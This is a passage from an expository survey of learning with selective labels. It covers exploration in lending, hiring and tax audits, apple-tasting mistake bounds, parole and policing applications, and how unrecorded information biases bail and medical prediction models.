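Adding an invented repayment for an applicant to the training data changes the applicant's prediction a lot if the lender has seen few similar borrowers, and very little if it has seen many of them default. Mistaken acceptances still produce real defaults, which correct later predictions.

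In the simple model with a separate repayment rate for each group, a single invented label gives little protection because it only lets the lender tolerate one more default. For the earlier group that repays 70% of the time, this cuts the chance that the lender drops it permanently from 43% to 18%. The invented labels must gain weight over time to rule out such mistakes.

The paper's theorem, which does use a growing weight, states that regret grows at most logarithmically if applicants are i.i.d., repayment probabilities vary smoothly with the features, and no probability lies within a fixed distance of 50%. But the printed formula for the weight cannot be quite right. It takes the larger of two quantities, and the second is always large enough to lift the average label around the applicant above 50%, so the lender would accept everyone and its regret would grow in proportion to time.

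The experiments used a constant weight of one, so the theorem doesn't cover them in any case. Pacchiano and colleagues turned three public datasets into lending problems, where the "good applicants" were people with incomes above $50,000, customers who responded to a bank's marketing, and images of the digit 5. They compared PLOT with three alternatives:

- a greedy rule;
- a rule that added random acceptances at a rate falling to 0.1%;
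- NeuralUCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to a neural network's predictions, at the best of four settings.

Over 2,000 batches of 32 cases, PLOT had the lowest regret on the digit images and was competitive on the other two datasets. Its results also varied less between runs than those of NeuralUCB and the greedy rule, although there were only five runs of each.

PLOT also chose which rejected applicants to accept better than a lottery would. Among applicants whom the first model rejected, it was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one. Suppose one in five rejected applicants would repay, and the lender gains 1 from each repayment and loses 1 from each default. If the lender chose among them by lottery, 20% of those accepted would repay, and it would lose an average of 0.6 per loan. If it were four times as likely to accept the good ones, half would repay, and the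 lender would break even on these loans.

Pacchiano and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to a changing population. They assume that the lender learns each outcome immediately, but real loans take months or years to repay.

### Interviewing to learn

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés. Accepting a candidate here means granting an interview, and the label is whether the firm then hires the person. About one in ten interviews led to a hire.

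Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the 2,617 people whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then let each algorithm choose among 39,947 later applicants, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters had. The supervised algorithm picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. It wasn't entirely static, because the researchers retrained it after every 100 applicants, but it gave no weight to what an interview might teach the firm. The exploring algorithm added a bonus to each prediction,

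1.96·√((x − x̄)ᵀV⁻¹(x − x̄)),

where x holds the applicant's features, x̄ their average, and V measures how much the features vary in the training data. The bonus has the same form as the earlier margin of error for a linear model, so it is largest for people with unusual features.

| | Recruiters | Supervised algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |
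| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The demographic figures are exact because the firm had this information for nearly everyone. The hiring figures for the algorithms are estimates because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing hiring outcomes in three ways.

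The first comparison covered only the people whom the firm interviewed. It took the top half of interviewees as scored by the exploring algorithm, and the top half as scored by a model of the recruiters' preferences. The firm had hired 17% of those who were only in the algorithm's top half and 6% of those who were only in the recruiter model's top half.

The figures in the table come from applying inverse-probability weighting to the interviewed people whom each algorithm would have chosen. This method requires that recruiters used no important information missing from the data, which is plausible because they never met the applicants and saw little that wasn't recorded. The estimates may still be based on few people. If recruiters interviewed an algorithm's 2,275 choices at the average rate of 6%, only about 130 of them had known outcomes.

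For the last approach, the researchers used the firm's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. Some applicants got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. Among them, the firm hired 8.5% of those the exploring algorithm scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. This difference is smaller than its margin of error, so it is weak evidence for the algorithm.

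An estimate of 27% also doesn't mean that the firm would have hired nearly three times as many people, because it may not have had the vacancies. In that case the benefit would be fewer interviews, about 840 instead of 2,275 for the same number of hires.

Both algorithms appear to have chosen better than the recruiters, but comparing the two doesn't show that exploration improved hiring. The exploring algorithm's estimated hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other's over the 16 months, though the two were about equal by the end. Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either algorithm improved with experience. One obstacle was that each could learn only from candidates whom both it and the recruiters had selected. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicant quality over time, exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively.

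The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees rose without any diversity target. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, Black and Hispanic applicants still made up 14% of interviewees, compared with 9.4% under the recruiters. The researchers also tried a quota that made the supervised algorithm's choices match the makeup of the applicant pool, and the algorithm's estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. They attribute the drop to having to fill the quota in every batch of 100 applicants, even when a batch lacked strong candidates from some groups.

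The bonus in this algorithm measures how unusual an applicant is, not the value of a label as Wei calculates it. An unusual applicant gets a large bonus even if the firm will rarely see anyone similar again, so the firm may accept an applicant to gain information it has little chance to use.

### Audits that also measure

Tax authorities also need labels to estimate how much tax the whole population underpays. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) put this figure at $441 billion a year in 2019. It audits suspicious returns to recover unpaid tax, and separately audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to make the estimate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

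Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would yield. It then converts the predictions into risk scores and groups returns with similar scores into bins. For each audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return from that bin at random. A setting in the scoring formula controls how strongly the audits concentrate on high-risk returns, and the agency can also set a minimum probability for every bin.

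Every return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can use inverse-probability weighting to estimate the average underpayment. Suppose three bins of 1,000 returns each have average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the agency allocates 100 audits in proportion to those scores. The bins then get about 10, 30 and 60 audits, so each audited return represents about 100, 33 or 17 returns, depending on its bin.

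Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. The agency had audited every return in these data, so the researchers knew what any choice of audits would have yielded, unlike in the hiring study. Each simulated year had more than 10,000 returns and a budget of 600 audits, and results arrived a year late. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. Bias and spread are for the estimate of average underpayment, as percentages of the true value, and the last column gives the number of audits that changed the tax due by less than $200.

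| Method | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy, estimate from the model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
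| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling raised more than three times as much revenue as random audits, and its revenue was statistically indistinguishable from the greedy method's. With 600 audits a year, the higher-revenue version would also result in about 93 fewer audits of compliant taxpayers than random selection.

Adaptive Bin Sampling does worse at measurement than the bias column alone suggests, because its estimates vary widely. When bias and spread are combined, the typical error in a single estimate is about 25% for the better version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for the greedy method and 10% for the greedy method with some random audits. The unbiased method may still be preferable because spread shrinks with more data, while bias may not. With 15,000 audits instead of 600, a spread of 24.5% would fall to roughly 5%. Henderson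 and colleagues also note that the IRS treats unbiased estimates as a policy priority, and a model that was off by only 6% in this test may be off by more in other years.

They also tried an optimistic method, which favoured returns whose predicted yield was uncertain. It led to more audits of people with incomes above $1 million than the greedy method did, but it didn't raise more revenue. Predictions for high earners varied more, but some of that variation came from outcomes that are hard to predict even with plenty of data. An uncertainty bonus helps only to the extent that an audit can reduce the uncertainty.

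### Who bears the cost

Exploration imposes losses on some people to improve decisions about others. If a bank makes exploratory loans to a group in which 30 of every 100 borrowers default, those defaults can damage the borrowers' creditworthiness, as Wei points out. A court that released more defendants to learn who reoffends would put the risk on victims, who have no part in the decision.

Defenders of exploration can answer that caution also harms people. A bank that never lends to the group turns away the other 70 borrowers, who would have repaid, and a court that detains everyone with a certain profile jails people who would not have committed a crime.

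Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on what the decision-maker counts. In the opening example, a default costs the lender 0.6. If it also costs the borrower 0.4, the first loan loses 0.3 on average, and the next loan has a negative expected value even after one repayment. But if the borrower also gains 0.4 from a loan that works out, the first loan loses only 0.1 on average, and the next has an expected value of 0.2 after one repayment. A lender can measure its own losses much more easily than the effects on borrowers. A large total gain also doesn't compensate the people who were harmed.

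Some objections concern fairness between candidates. A lottery can accept one applicant and reject another with the same recorded attributes. Wei notes that people may object to making such consequential decisions at random. The threshold rule avoids lotteries but creates what Wei calls "sequence unfairness", because early applicants face a more lenient standard than later ones. Later applicants can also be rejected because other borrowers defaulted.

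Decision-makers can reduce the harm by exploring only just below the cut-off, though they then observe no outcomes for candidates further down. They can also make each trial smaller. *Exploration for Human Capital*, a study of the job market for MBA graduates, finds that firms value probationary work, which lets them learn about candidates before offering a full-time job. It also finds that uncertainty about candidates deters hiring more strongly when firing and replacing people is expensive. A lender could likewise start with small loans. These measure a slightly different outcome, though, because someone who repays $500 may not be able to repay $20,000.

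Accepting candidates in order to learn is easier to justify when they can consent. Loan and job applicants have asked to be accepted, and a lender can explain the risks and let them decline. Taxpayers can't refuse an audit, which is one reason critics object to random audits of people who have done nothing wrong. In bail decisions, releasing defendants can put others at risk even if the defendants consent and the experiment is small. Researchers can still learn from differences between judges without asking any of them to release more people, much as Li and colleagues used differences between lenient and strict recruiters. However, this method provides labels only for defendants whom at least some judges already release.

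## Worst-case limits when only acceptance gives feedback

Most of the error bounds so far assume that candidates come from a stable population. This assumption fails if a recession changes who applies for loans, or if fraudsters study a lender's decisions and adapt their applications. Learning theorists handle such cases by assuming nothing about where candidates come from. They imagine an adversary who picks every candidate to cause as many mistakes as possible, and they look for methods that limit the mistakes even then.

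Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple Tasting*, combined this worst case with selective labels. Their learner inspects apples one at a time and must taste an apple to find out whether it is good. For a lender, each of T rounds runs as follows.

1. The adversary picks an applicant with features x and label y.
2. The lender sees x and accepts or rejects the applicant.
3. The lender sees y only if it accepted.

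Accepting a bad candidate and rejecting a good one each count as one mistake. The lender sees its wrong acceptances but not its wrong rejections.

### Counting mistakes

Learning error is undefined without a fixed distribution of candidates, so the theory bounds the number of mistakes on the T candidates who arrive. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the share of candidates the learner misjudges tends to zero, whatever order they arrive in.

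Researchers still have to restrict the labels, because an adversary who could label candidates by coin flip would make any learner wrong half the time. In the noise-free version, some rule in a known class labels every candidate correctly, and the learner has to find it. In the noisy version, every rule in the class may make errors, so researchers bound regret, which is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best single rule in the class, chosen with hindsight.

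### How often to taste

Suppose applicants come from a very large number of employers, and everyone from the same employer has the same label. At most one employer has staff who repay, and everybody else defaults. A lender that saw every label could reject everyone until a good applicant turned up, then accept all later applicants from that employer, making only one mistake. Under apple tasting, a lender that rejects everyone never discovers the good employer, so the adversary can cause a mistake in every round by sending that employer's staff.

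Helmbold and colleagues run the full-feedback method but, with a small probability q, accept a candidate it would reject. Over T candidates, this adds at most qT needless acceptances on average. If the method is wrongly rejecting the good employer's staff, each new applicant from there has a chance q of getting a loan and exposing the error, so the lender rejects 1/q − 1 of them on average before it finds out. With T = 10,000, the two figures are as follows.

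| Tasting probability q | Needless tastings | Good applicants rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 1,009 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 1,009 |

The sum qT + 1/q is smallest at q = 1/√T, where each term equals √T and the total is 2√T. A lender with a million applicants would lend to one in a thousand just to learn whether they repay, and would make about 2,000 mistakes, or 0.2% of its decisions instead of 2%.

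In general, suppose the full-feedback method makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections on any sequence. The version with tasting then makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes on average, with q = √(M₋/T). The lender passes on only the labels it sees, but the limits M₊ and M₋ hold for any sequence and so also for this shorter one.

The bound holds on average. With q = 1%, the lender has about a 5% chance of rejecting 300 good applicants in a row before accepting one. The best q also depends on what each mistake costs. For the earlier lender that breaks even at 80%, a default costs 0.8 and a missed good loan costs 0.2, so the best q for 10,000 applicants is 0.5%.

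### Which classes of rules can be learned

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also titled *Apple Tasting*, worked out how the number of mistakes grows for every class of rules. Without noise, the growth depends on a quantity they call the effective width. They define it using tree diagrams, but it can also be described in terms of a learner that sees every label and must keep its wrong acceptances below some fixed number, however long the sequence. The effective width is one more than the number of wrong rejections that the adversary can force on this learner.

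The worst-case number of mistakes under apple tasting can depend on T in only three ways. It stays below a constant if the effective width is 1, grows like √T if the width is larger but finite, and grows in proportion to T if the width is infinite, because the adversary can force that many mistakes. For a finite width W of at least 2, the upper bound is a constant plus 2√((W − 1)T), which is the tasting formula with M₋ = W − 1. On long sequences, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

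| Class of rules | Effective width | Mistakes with full feedback | Mistakes under apple tasting | Regret under apple tasting with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every employer is good except one | 1 | 1 | 1 | about √T |
| Every employer is bad except one | 2 | 1 | about √T | about √T |
| A cut-off anywhere on a continuous score | infinite | proportional to T | proportional to T | proportional to T |

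With one bad employer, the lender accepts everybody until the first default, then rejects that employer's staff. A similar method works for any finite list of rules. The lender accepts a candidate whenever at least one rule that still fits the data would accept them. The lender never wrongly rejects anyone, and each wrong acceptance eliminates at least one rule, so with N rules the lender makes at most N − 1 mistakes.

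Cut-off rules are the hardest of the three. The adversary first sends an applicant with a score of 0.5 and labels them by coin flip. If the label is good, the true cut-off is at most 0.5 and the next applicant scores 0.25. If it is bad, the next applicant scores 0.75. Because the adversary halves the remaining interval each time, it can label every applicant by coin flip and there will always be a cut-off that fits all the labels so far. The learner is wrong half the time even if it sees every label.

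The ordinary rule of credit scoring is therefore unlearnable in the worst case, but the adversary needs ever finer scores, about a millionth apart after 20 applicants. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, there are only 1,001 possible cut-offs, so the number of mistakes is limited however many applicants there are, though the limit can be as high as 1,000. For 10,000 applicants, random tasting has a better guarantee of about 609 mistakes. This guarantee depends on how many mistakes a lender with full feedback would make, which is at most nine using binary search.

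### Adding noise

The Littlestone dimension, L, is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback and no noise. It is 1 for both employer classes and infinite for cut-offs on a continuous score. Raman and colleagues show that the effective width is finite exactly when L is finite, so hiding the labels of rejected candidates never makes a learnable class unlearnable.

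With noise, they prove that the best possible regret is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT·ln T). Regret already grows like √(LT) when the learner sees every label, so one-sided feedback adds at most a factor of order √(ln T). Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, explain that apple tasting is an "easy" game with limited feedback, meaning that regret grows like √T. They also give a Bayesian method that nearly achieves this rate when labels follow a logistic model.

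For noisy labels, Raman and colleagues use a method that keeps a weight on each rule. Suppose a lender's rules are 100 scorecards. It accepts an applicant with a probability that rises with the total weight of the scorecards in favour. When it sees a label, it lowers the weights of the scorecards that were wrong. It lowers them more if the applicant had little chance of acceptance, to make up for the unseen labels of similar applicants it rejected. For 10,000 applicants, the lender gives everyone at least a 1.5% chance of acceptance and makes at most 644 more mistakes on average than the best scorecard.

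### Learning without a lottery

An adversary who knows a fixed tasting schedule can exploit it. If a lender accepts every hundredth applicant, the adversary can send bad applicants in those rounds and good ones in the rest. Out of 10,000 applicants, the lender then rejects 9,900 good ones and learns nothing from its 100 loans. A lottery prevents this because the adversary can't predict the draw.

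A lender can also avoid the trap by counting rejections separately for each employer. Once it has rejected 100 applicants from an employer, it accepts the next one. With one good employer, it rejects at most 100 good applicants and makes at most 100 needless loans. Raman and colleagues prove a bound of 1 + 2√T for a method of this kind when L = 1.

When labels have no noise, deterministic methods can learn every class that randomised methods can. Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved this earlier conjecture in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*. Their bound is of order √(L·T·log T), compared with √(L·T) for randomised methods, and for some classes deterministic methods cannot avoid the extra factor.

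The gap can be much larger when the best rule makes errors. If it makes k errors, a deterministic learner's mistakes can grow roughly like √(kT), while a randomised learner's grow roughly like k + √T. With T = 10,000 and k = 100, those expressions are 1,000 and 200. A lender that avoids randomising its decisions because people object to lotteries may therefore make many more mistakes.

### Letting the learner choose the order

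Employers often read all the applications before deciding whom to interview, and Jacquillat and Li's firm also chooses from a known pool of sites. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study a learner that sees all n candidates at the start and decides which one to consider next.

Cut-off rules are easy to learn when the learner chooses the order of the candidates. It starts with the highest score and works down, accepting candidates until one turns out to be bad. Everyone with a lower score must also be bad, so it rejects the rest. The learner makes only one mistake this way, whereas an adversary who controls the order can make it wrong half the time.

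Choosing the order helps much less when there is at most one good employer, because nothing distinguishes the employers before the first loan. Suppose 100 employers each have 100 applicants. A learner that tries only a few employers may reject all 100 good applicants, while one that tries most of them makes many bad loans. Devale and colleagues' argument shows that an adversary can force at least 66 mistakes on average. This limit also applies when the learner can't choose the order, since choosing can only help.

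Learnability now depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of candidates that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs, because no cut-off accepts a lower scorer while rejecting a higher one. If the VC dimension is infinite, as it is for the class of all rules, the adversary can still force a number of mistakes proportional to n.

For classes with finite VC dimension, the other possible rates without noise are constant, at most logarithmic in n, and roughly √n. The √n rate applies if, for any number s, there are s candidates such that one rule rejects them all and, for each candidate, another rule accepts only that one. The good-employer class has this property. Devale and colleagues give an example of a class in the logarithmic category, but it is artificial.

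If the labels are fixed in advance, accepting some candidates at random works well here too. The learner accepts a random sample of about √(VC·n) of the n candidates, where VC is the VC dimension, and uses their labels to classify the rest. It makes at most 2√(VC·n) + 1 mistakes on average. Linear classifiers with ten features have a VC dimension of 11, so with 10,000 candidates the learner would accept about 332 at random and make at most about 664 mistakes on average, provided that some linear rule fits every label exactly.

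### Parole decisions and police patrols

*Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) applies apple tasting to parole. The parole board accepts a candidate by releasing a prisoner, and the label is whether that person reoffends. If a wrongful detention and a release followed by a crime each count as one mistake, the same guarantee holds as before, M₊ + 2√(T·M₋). With 10,000 prisoners and M₋ = 1, the board would release 1% of the prisoners its classifier expects to reoffend.

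The guarantee is useful only if M₋ is small, which requires a nearly perfect way to predict reoffending. If the classifier would wrongly detain 500 of the 10,000 prisoners even with full feedback, the second term alone is 4,472. The regret bound for noisy labels doesn't need a perfect rule, but it compares the board only with the best available rule, which may make thousands of mistakes.

Ensign and colleagues concede that releasing prisoners at random may not be practical. They suggest that randomly assigning cases to judges could serve the same purpose if the average chance of release were close to one half for every kind of prisoner, but acknowledge that this may fail for serious crimes such as murder. Tasting itself requires a release probability of only about q, which is much lower than one half.

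For policing, they consider a department that divides k officers among d areas each day, and assume that each officer can catch one crime. If area i has oᵢ crimes and aᵢ officers, the department sees only the smaller of the two numbers. It wants to minimise uncaught crimes, Σ max(oᵢ − aᵢ, 0), which it can't observe. However, it can observe the number of officers who caught nothing, Σ max(aᵢ − oᵢ, 0), and

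uncaught crimes − idle officers = total crimes − k.

The number of uncaught crimes minus the number of idle officers equals total crimes minus total officers. This difference doesn't depend on where the officers go, so minimising idle officers also minimises uncaught crimes. Suppose three areas have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, and the department sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers. Five crimes go uncaught and two officers are idle, a difference of three, which equals seven crimes minus four officers.

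This lets the department use a standard bandit method, whose exploration guards against the runaway feedback. After T days, the method's regret compared with the best fixed allocation is at most of order kd√(kT). If residents reported every crime, the bound would be of order kd√(T·log k), which is about five times smaller for 100 officers.

These guarantees take a long time to become informative. Regret cannot exceed k per day, because at most k officers can be idle. With 100 officers and ten areas, and ignoring constants, the bound for the case without reports falls below that trivial limit only after 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

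### Abstaining on suspicious cases

Other researchers weaken the adversary and let the learner abstain. For example, a program that reads medical scans could pass an unusual image to a doctor. In a model introduced by Goel and co-authors, clean cases are drawn i.i.d. from a fixed distribution. The adversary can insert any number of other cases among them, and the learner doesn't know which are which. A single rule from a known class determines every label, including those of the inserted cases. Wrong predictions always count as mistakes, but abstentions count only on clean cases.

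In one version of the problem, the learner sees the label if it predicts either 0 or 1, but not if it abstains. A lender who rejects an applicant doesn't see the label, even when sure of it, so these results don't transfer directly to lending.

Cut-off rules show why hiding the labels does the learner so little harm. Suppose the learner knows the distribution of clean scores, and its past mistakes have narrowed the true cut-off to a gap between two scores. When a new score falls inside the gap, the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave more of the clean distribution in the gap. If the prediction is wrong, at most half of the clean distribution in the gap remains there. After 14 mistakes, the gap contains less than one ten-thousandth of the clean distribution, and the learner abstains on every score inside it. Over 10,000 cases, it abstains on less than one clean case on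 average. The adversary can keep inserting scores in the gap, but they cause no more mistakes. The learner changes its model only after mistakes, which always reveal the label, so it never needs the labels of cases on which it abstained.

The problem is harder if the learner doesn't know the clean distribution and has to rely on past cases, some of which the adversary chose. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension. Over T cases, its mistakes and its abstentions on clean cases can both grow like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced both bounds to √(dT), where d is the VC dimension. For 10,000 cases and d = 1, each bound falls from 1,000 to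 100, ignoring constants.

A learner can also trade one kind of error for the other, making about T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) clean abstentions for any α from 0 up to 1. With α = 1/4, it would make about 10 mistakes and 1,000 clean abstentions on the same 10,000 cases. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

The same guarantee holds, up to constants, when abstaining hides the label. The learner still sees the features of every case, so it can count how many past cases its model leaves undecided. As in the cut-off example, it updates the model only after mistakes. The proof also requires the learner to reset the model from time to time.

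These guarantees assume noise-free labels and an adversary who fixes the inserted cases in advance. Yu and Blanchard left open whether similar guarantees hold for every class with a finite VC dimension when the adversary can choose those cases in response to the learner. Blanchard and colleagues have a bound for linear classifiers in that setting, but it includes a term of order p⁵·log⁵T for p features and T cases. With two features, and ignoring constants, this term exceeds T until T reaches about 60 million.

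### What a bound on mistakes leaves open

A learner can make few mistakes in total and still be wrong about the people it rejects. Suppose the good employer has only 50 staff among the 10,000 applicants, and the lender accepts each applicant it would otherwise reject with a probability of 1%. The lender then has about a 60% chance of accepting none of the 50. If that happens, its model is wrong about every member of the group, but its 50 wrong rejections are well within the roughly 200 mistakes the guarantee allows. The earlier bounds for a fixed cut-off do limit the error below that cut-off, but they require a stable population and an unbiased initial sample.

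A regret bound also permits poor decisions if every rule in the class is poor. If the best of the 100 scorecards misjudges 3,000 applicants, the lender may misjudge 3,644.

Ensign and colleagues draw a similar distinction in policing between minimising uncaught crime and learning each area's crime rate, and systems like PredPol aim to learn the rates. If one area always has more crimes than the department has officers, sending every officer there gives no regret, but the department learns nothing about the other areas.

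## When decisions used information the data do not record

Weighting cases by their chance of acceptance corrects a skewed sample only if past decisions depended on recorded features alone. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial also sees things the data do not record, such as the defendant's demeanour in court. If demeanour helps predict who will return for trial, released and detained defendants differ even when their records match.

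Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history. Half seem composed in court, and 5% of these would fail to appear for trial if released. The other half seem agitated, and 40% of these would fail to appear if released. The judge releases everyone who seems composed and two-fifths of those who seem agitated.

| | Composed | Agitated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
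| Released | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Released and failed to appear | 25 | 80 | 105 |
| Would fail to appear if all were released | 25 | 200 | 225 |

The recorded failure rate is 15% (105 out of 700). The true rate for defendants with this record is 22.5%, because 40% of the 300 whom the judge detained would have failed if released. With a million such cases, a model would still predict 15%, with less statistical uncertainty. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) makes the same point about a classifier's error rate.

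### Bounds without assumptions

An analyst who doesn't know about demeanour can still bound the failure rate, as with the German bank's default rate. The judge released 70% of defendants and 15% of those failed to appear, which is 10.5% of all defendants. If the judge had released everyone, the failure rate would have been between 10.5% and 40.5%.

If a share π of cases is accepted and a share μ of those has the outcome, the outcome rate among all cases lies between πμ and πμ + (1 − π). The width of this range is 1 − π, the share of cases without labels. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind in work that began in 1989.

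The range is often too wide to be useful. In the 2012 LendingClub data that Mansouri uses, 8,644 loans ended in default, and the default rate for all applicants could be anything from 2.2% to 88.6%. A wide range can still settle some decisions. A court that detains only groups with a failure rate above 50% would release the defendants in the example, since their rate is at most 40.5%.

### How hidden information can reverse a ranking

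Unrecorded information can shift a model's predictions up or down. It can also make the model rank patients in the wrong order, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows for heart disease. Doctors first take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and then send some patients for an invasive test that gives a definite diagnosis.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 10% have a form of the disease that doesn't affect the ECG. Another 30% of the abnormal group have a form that does. Doctors test 80% of the abnormal group, whatever their symptoms. In the normal group, they test mostly people with alarming symptoms. Those symptoms occur in 80 of the 100 people with the disease and 45 of the 900 without it.

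| ECG | Ill among tested patients | Ill among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 of 125 (64%) | 20 of 875 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 320 of 800 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means a higher risk. This is true of those patients, because doctors had some other reason to test the ones with normal ECGs. It is badly wrong for the untested patients, whom a hospital would want the model to screen.

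The paper found this reversal in data from an American emergency department. Three models were trained on patients who had the invasive test, to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 on tested patients. On untested patients, where the outcome was a major cardiac event within 30 days, they scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

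The change of outcome could explain part of that drop, since untreated heart disease doesn't always cause a major event within a month, and such events have other causes. But the researchers also trained models on records from a Chinese hospital and tried them on the same untested patients. Models for types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. The change of outcome was the same for all of these models, so it can't fully explain the drop.

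### Contraction

Some judges release more defendants than others. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and co-authors, uses a method called contraction, which relies on these differences to compare a model with human judges without guessing any missing outcomes.

1. Find a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that all judges see similar defendants.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. Their outcomes are known.
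3. Rank them by risk, using a model trained on other cases.
4. Remove the riskiest from the list, as if the model had detained them, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
5. Count the failures among those who remain and compare the number with the stricter judge's failures, as a share of all the defendants each judge saw.

Suppose a lenient judge and a stricter judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 150 fail to appear, and the stricter judge releases 800, of whom 120 fail to appear. The model would detain 100 of the 900 people the lenient judge released. If 50 of those 100 failed to appear, 100 failures would remain, 20 fewer than under the stricter judge.

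The model was still trained on selective labels. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a badly trained model would pick the wrong people to detain and so perform worse.

Contraction depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. If the most lenient judge gets easier cases, the model looks better than it is. The method also can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the judge does. If that judge heard few cases, the result is imprecise.

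The comparison also favours the model somewhat. The lenient judge has already detained 100 people, perhaps because of their demeanour, and the model only adds to those detentions. If the lenient judge is unusually good at reading defendants, that skill improves the model's measured results.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction to study bail decisions in New York City. Their data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Without further assumptions, the failure rate if all defendants had been released could be anywhere from 11.2% to 37.6%.

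New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk. They used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

The model predicted an average 62.6% risk of failing to appear for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges therefore didn't have unrecorded information showing that these defendants were safe to release.

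A judge might still have released them knowingly, out of reluctance to jail anyone. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into fifths by leniency, comparing only cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. If stricter judges ranked defendants by risk and differed only in using a lower risk threshold for detention, they would detain the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. The 2017 working paper gives these comparisons with the most lenient fifth.

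| | Increase in detention rate | Reduction in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model, same increase in detention | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Model, same reduction in failures | 2.8 points | 9.9% |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Model, same increase in detention | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
| Model, same reduction in failures | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

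The second fifth could have made all of its extra detentions among the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only about a third came from that group.

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case. In the version published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that this would cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. Because the data lack outcomes for defendants whom judges detained but the model would release, the researchers filled them in from released defendants with similar records.

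This reintroduces the problem of unrecorded information. In the researchers' example, judges see gang tattoos that the data don't record, and never release a young defendant who has one. The method would then assign every detained young defendant the failure rate of young defendants without tattoos.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" tested how much unrecorded information could matter by assuming that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. About 58% of the reduction in failures remained, or about 44% of the reduction in detention, leaving a cut of roughly 14% in failures or 19% in detention. The gains hold up fairly well because most of them come from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and those people's outcomes are known.

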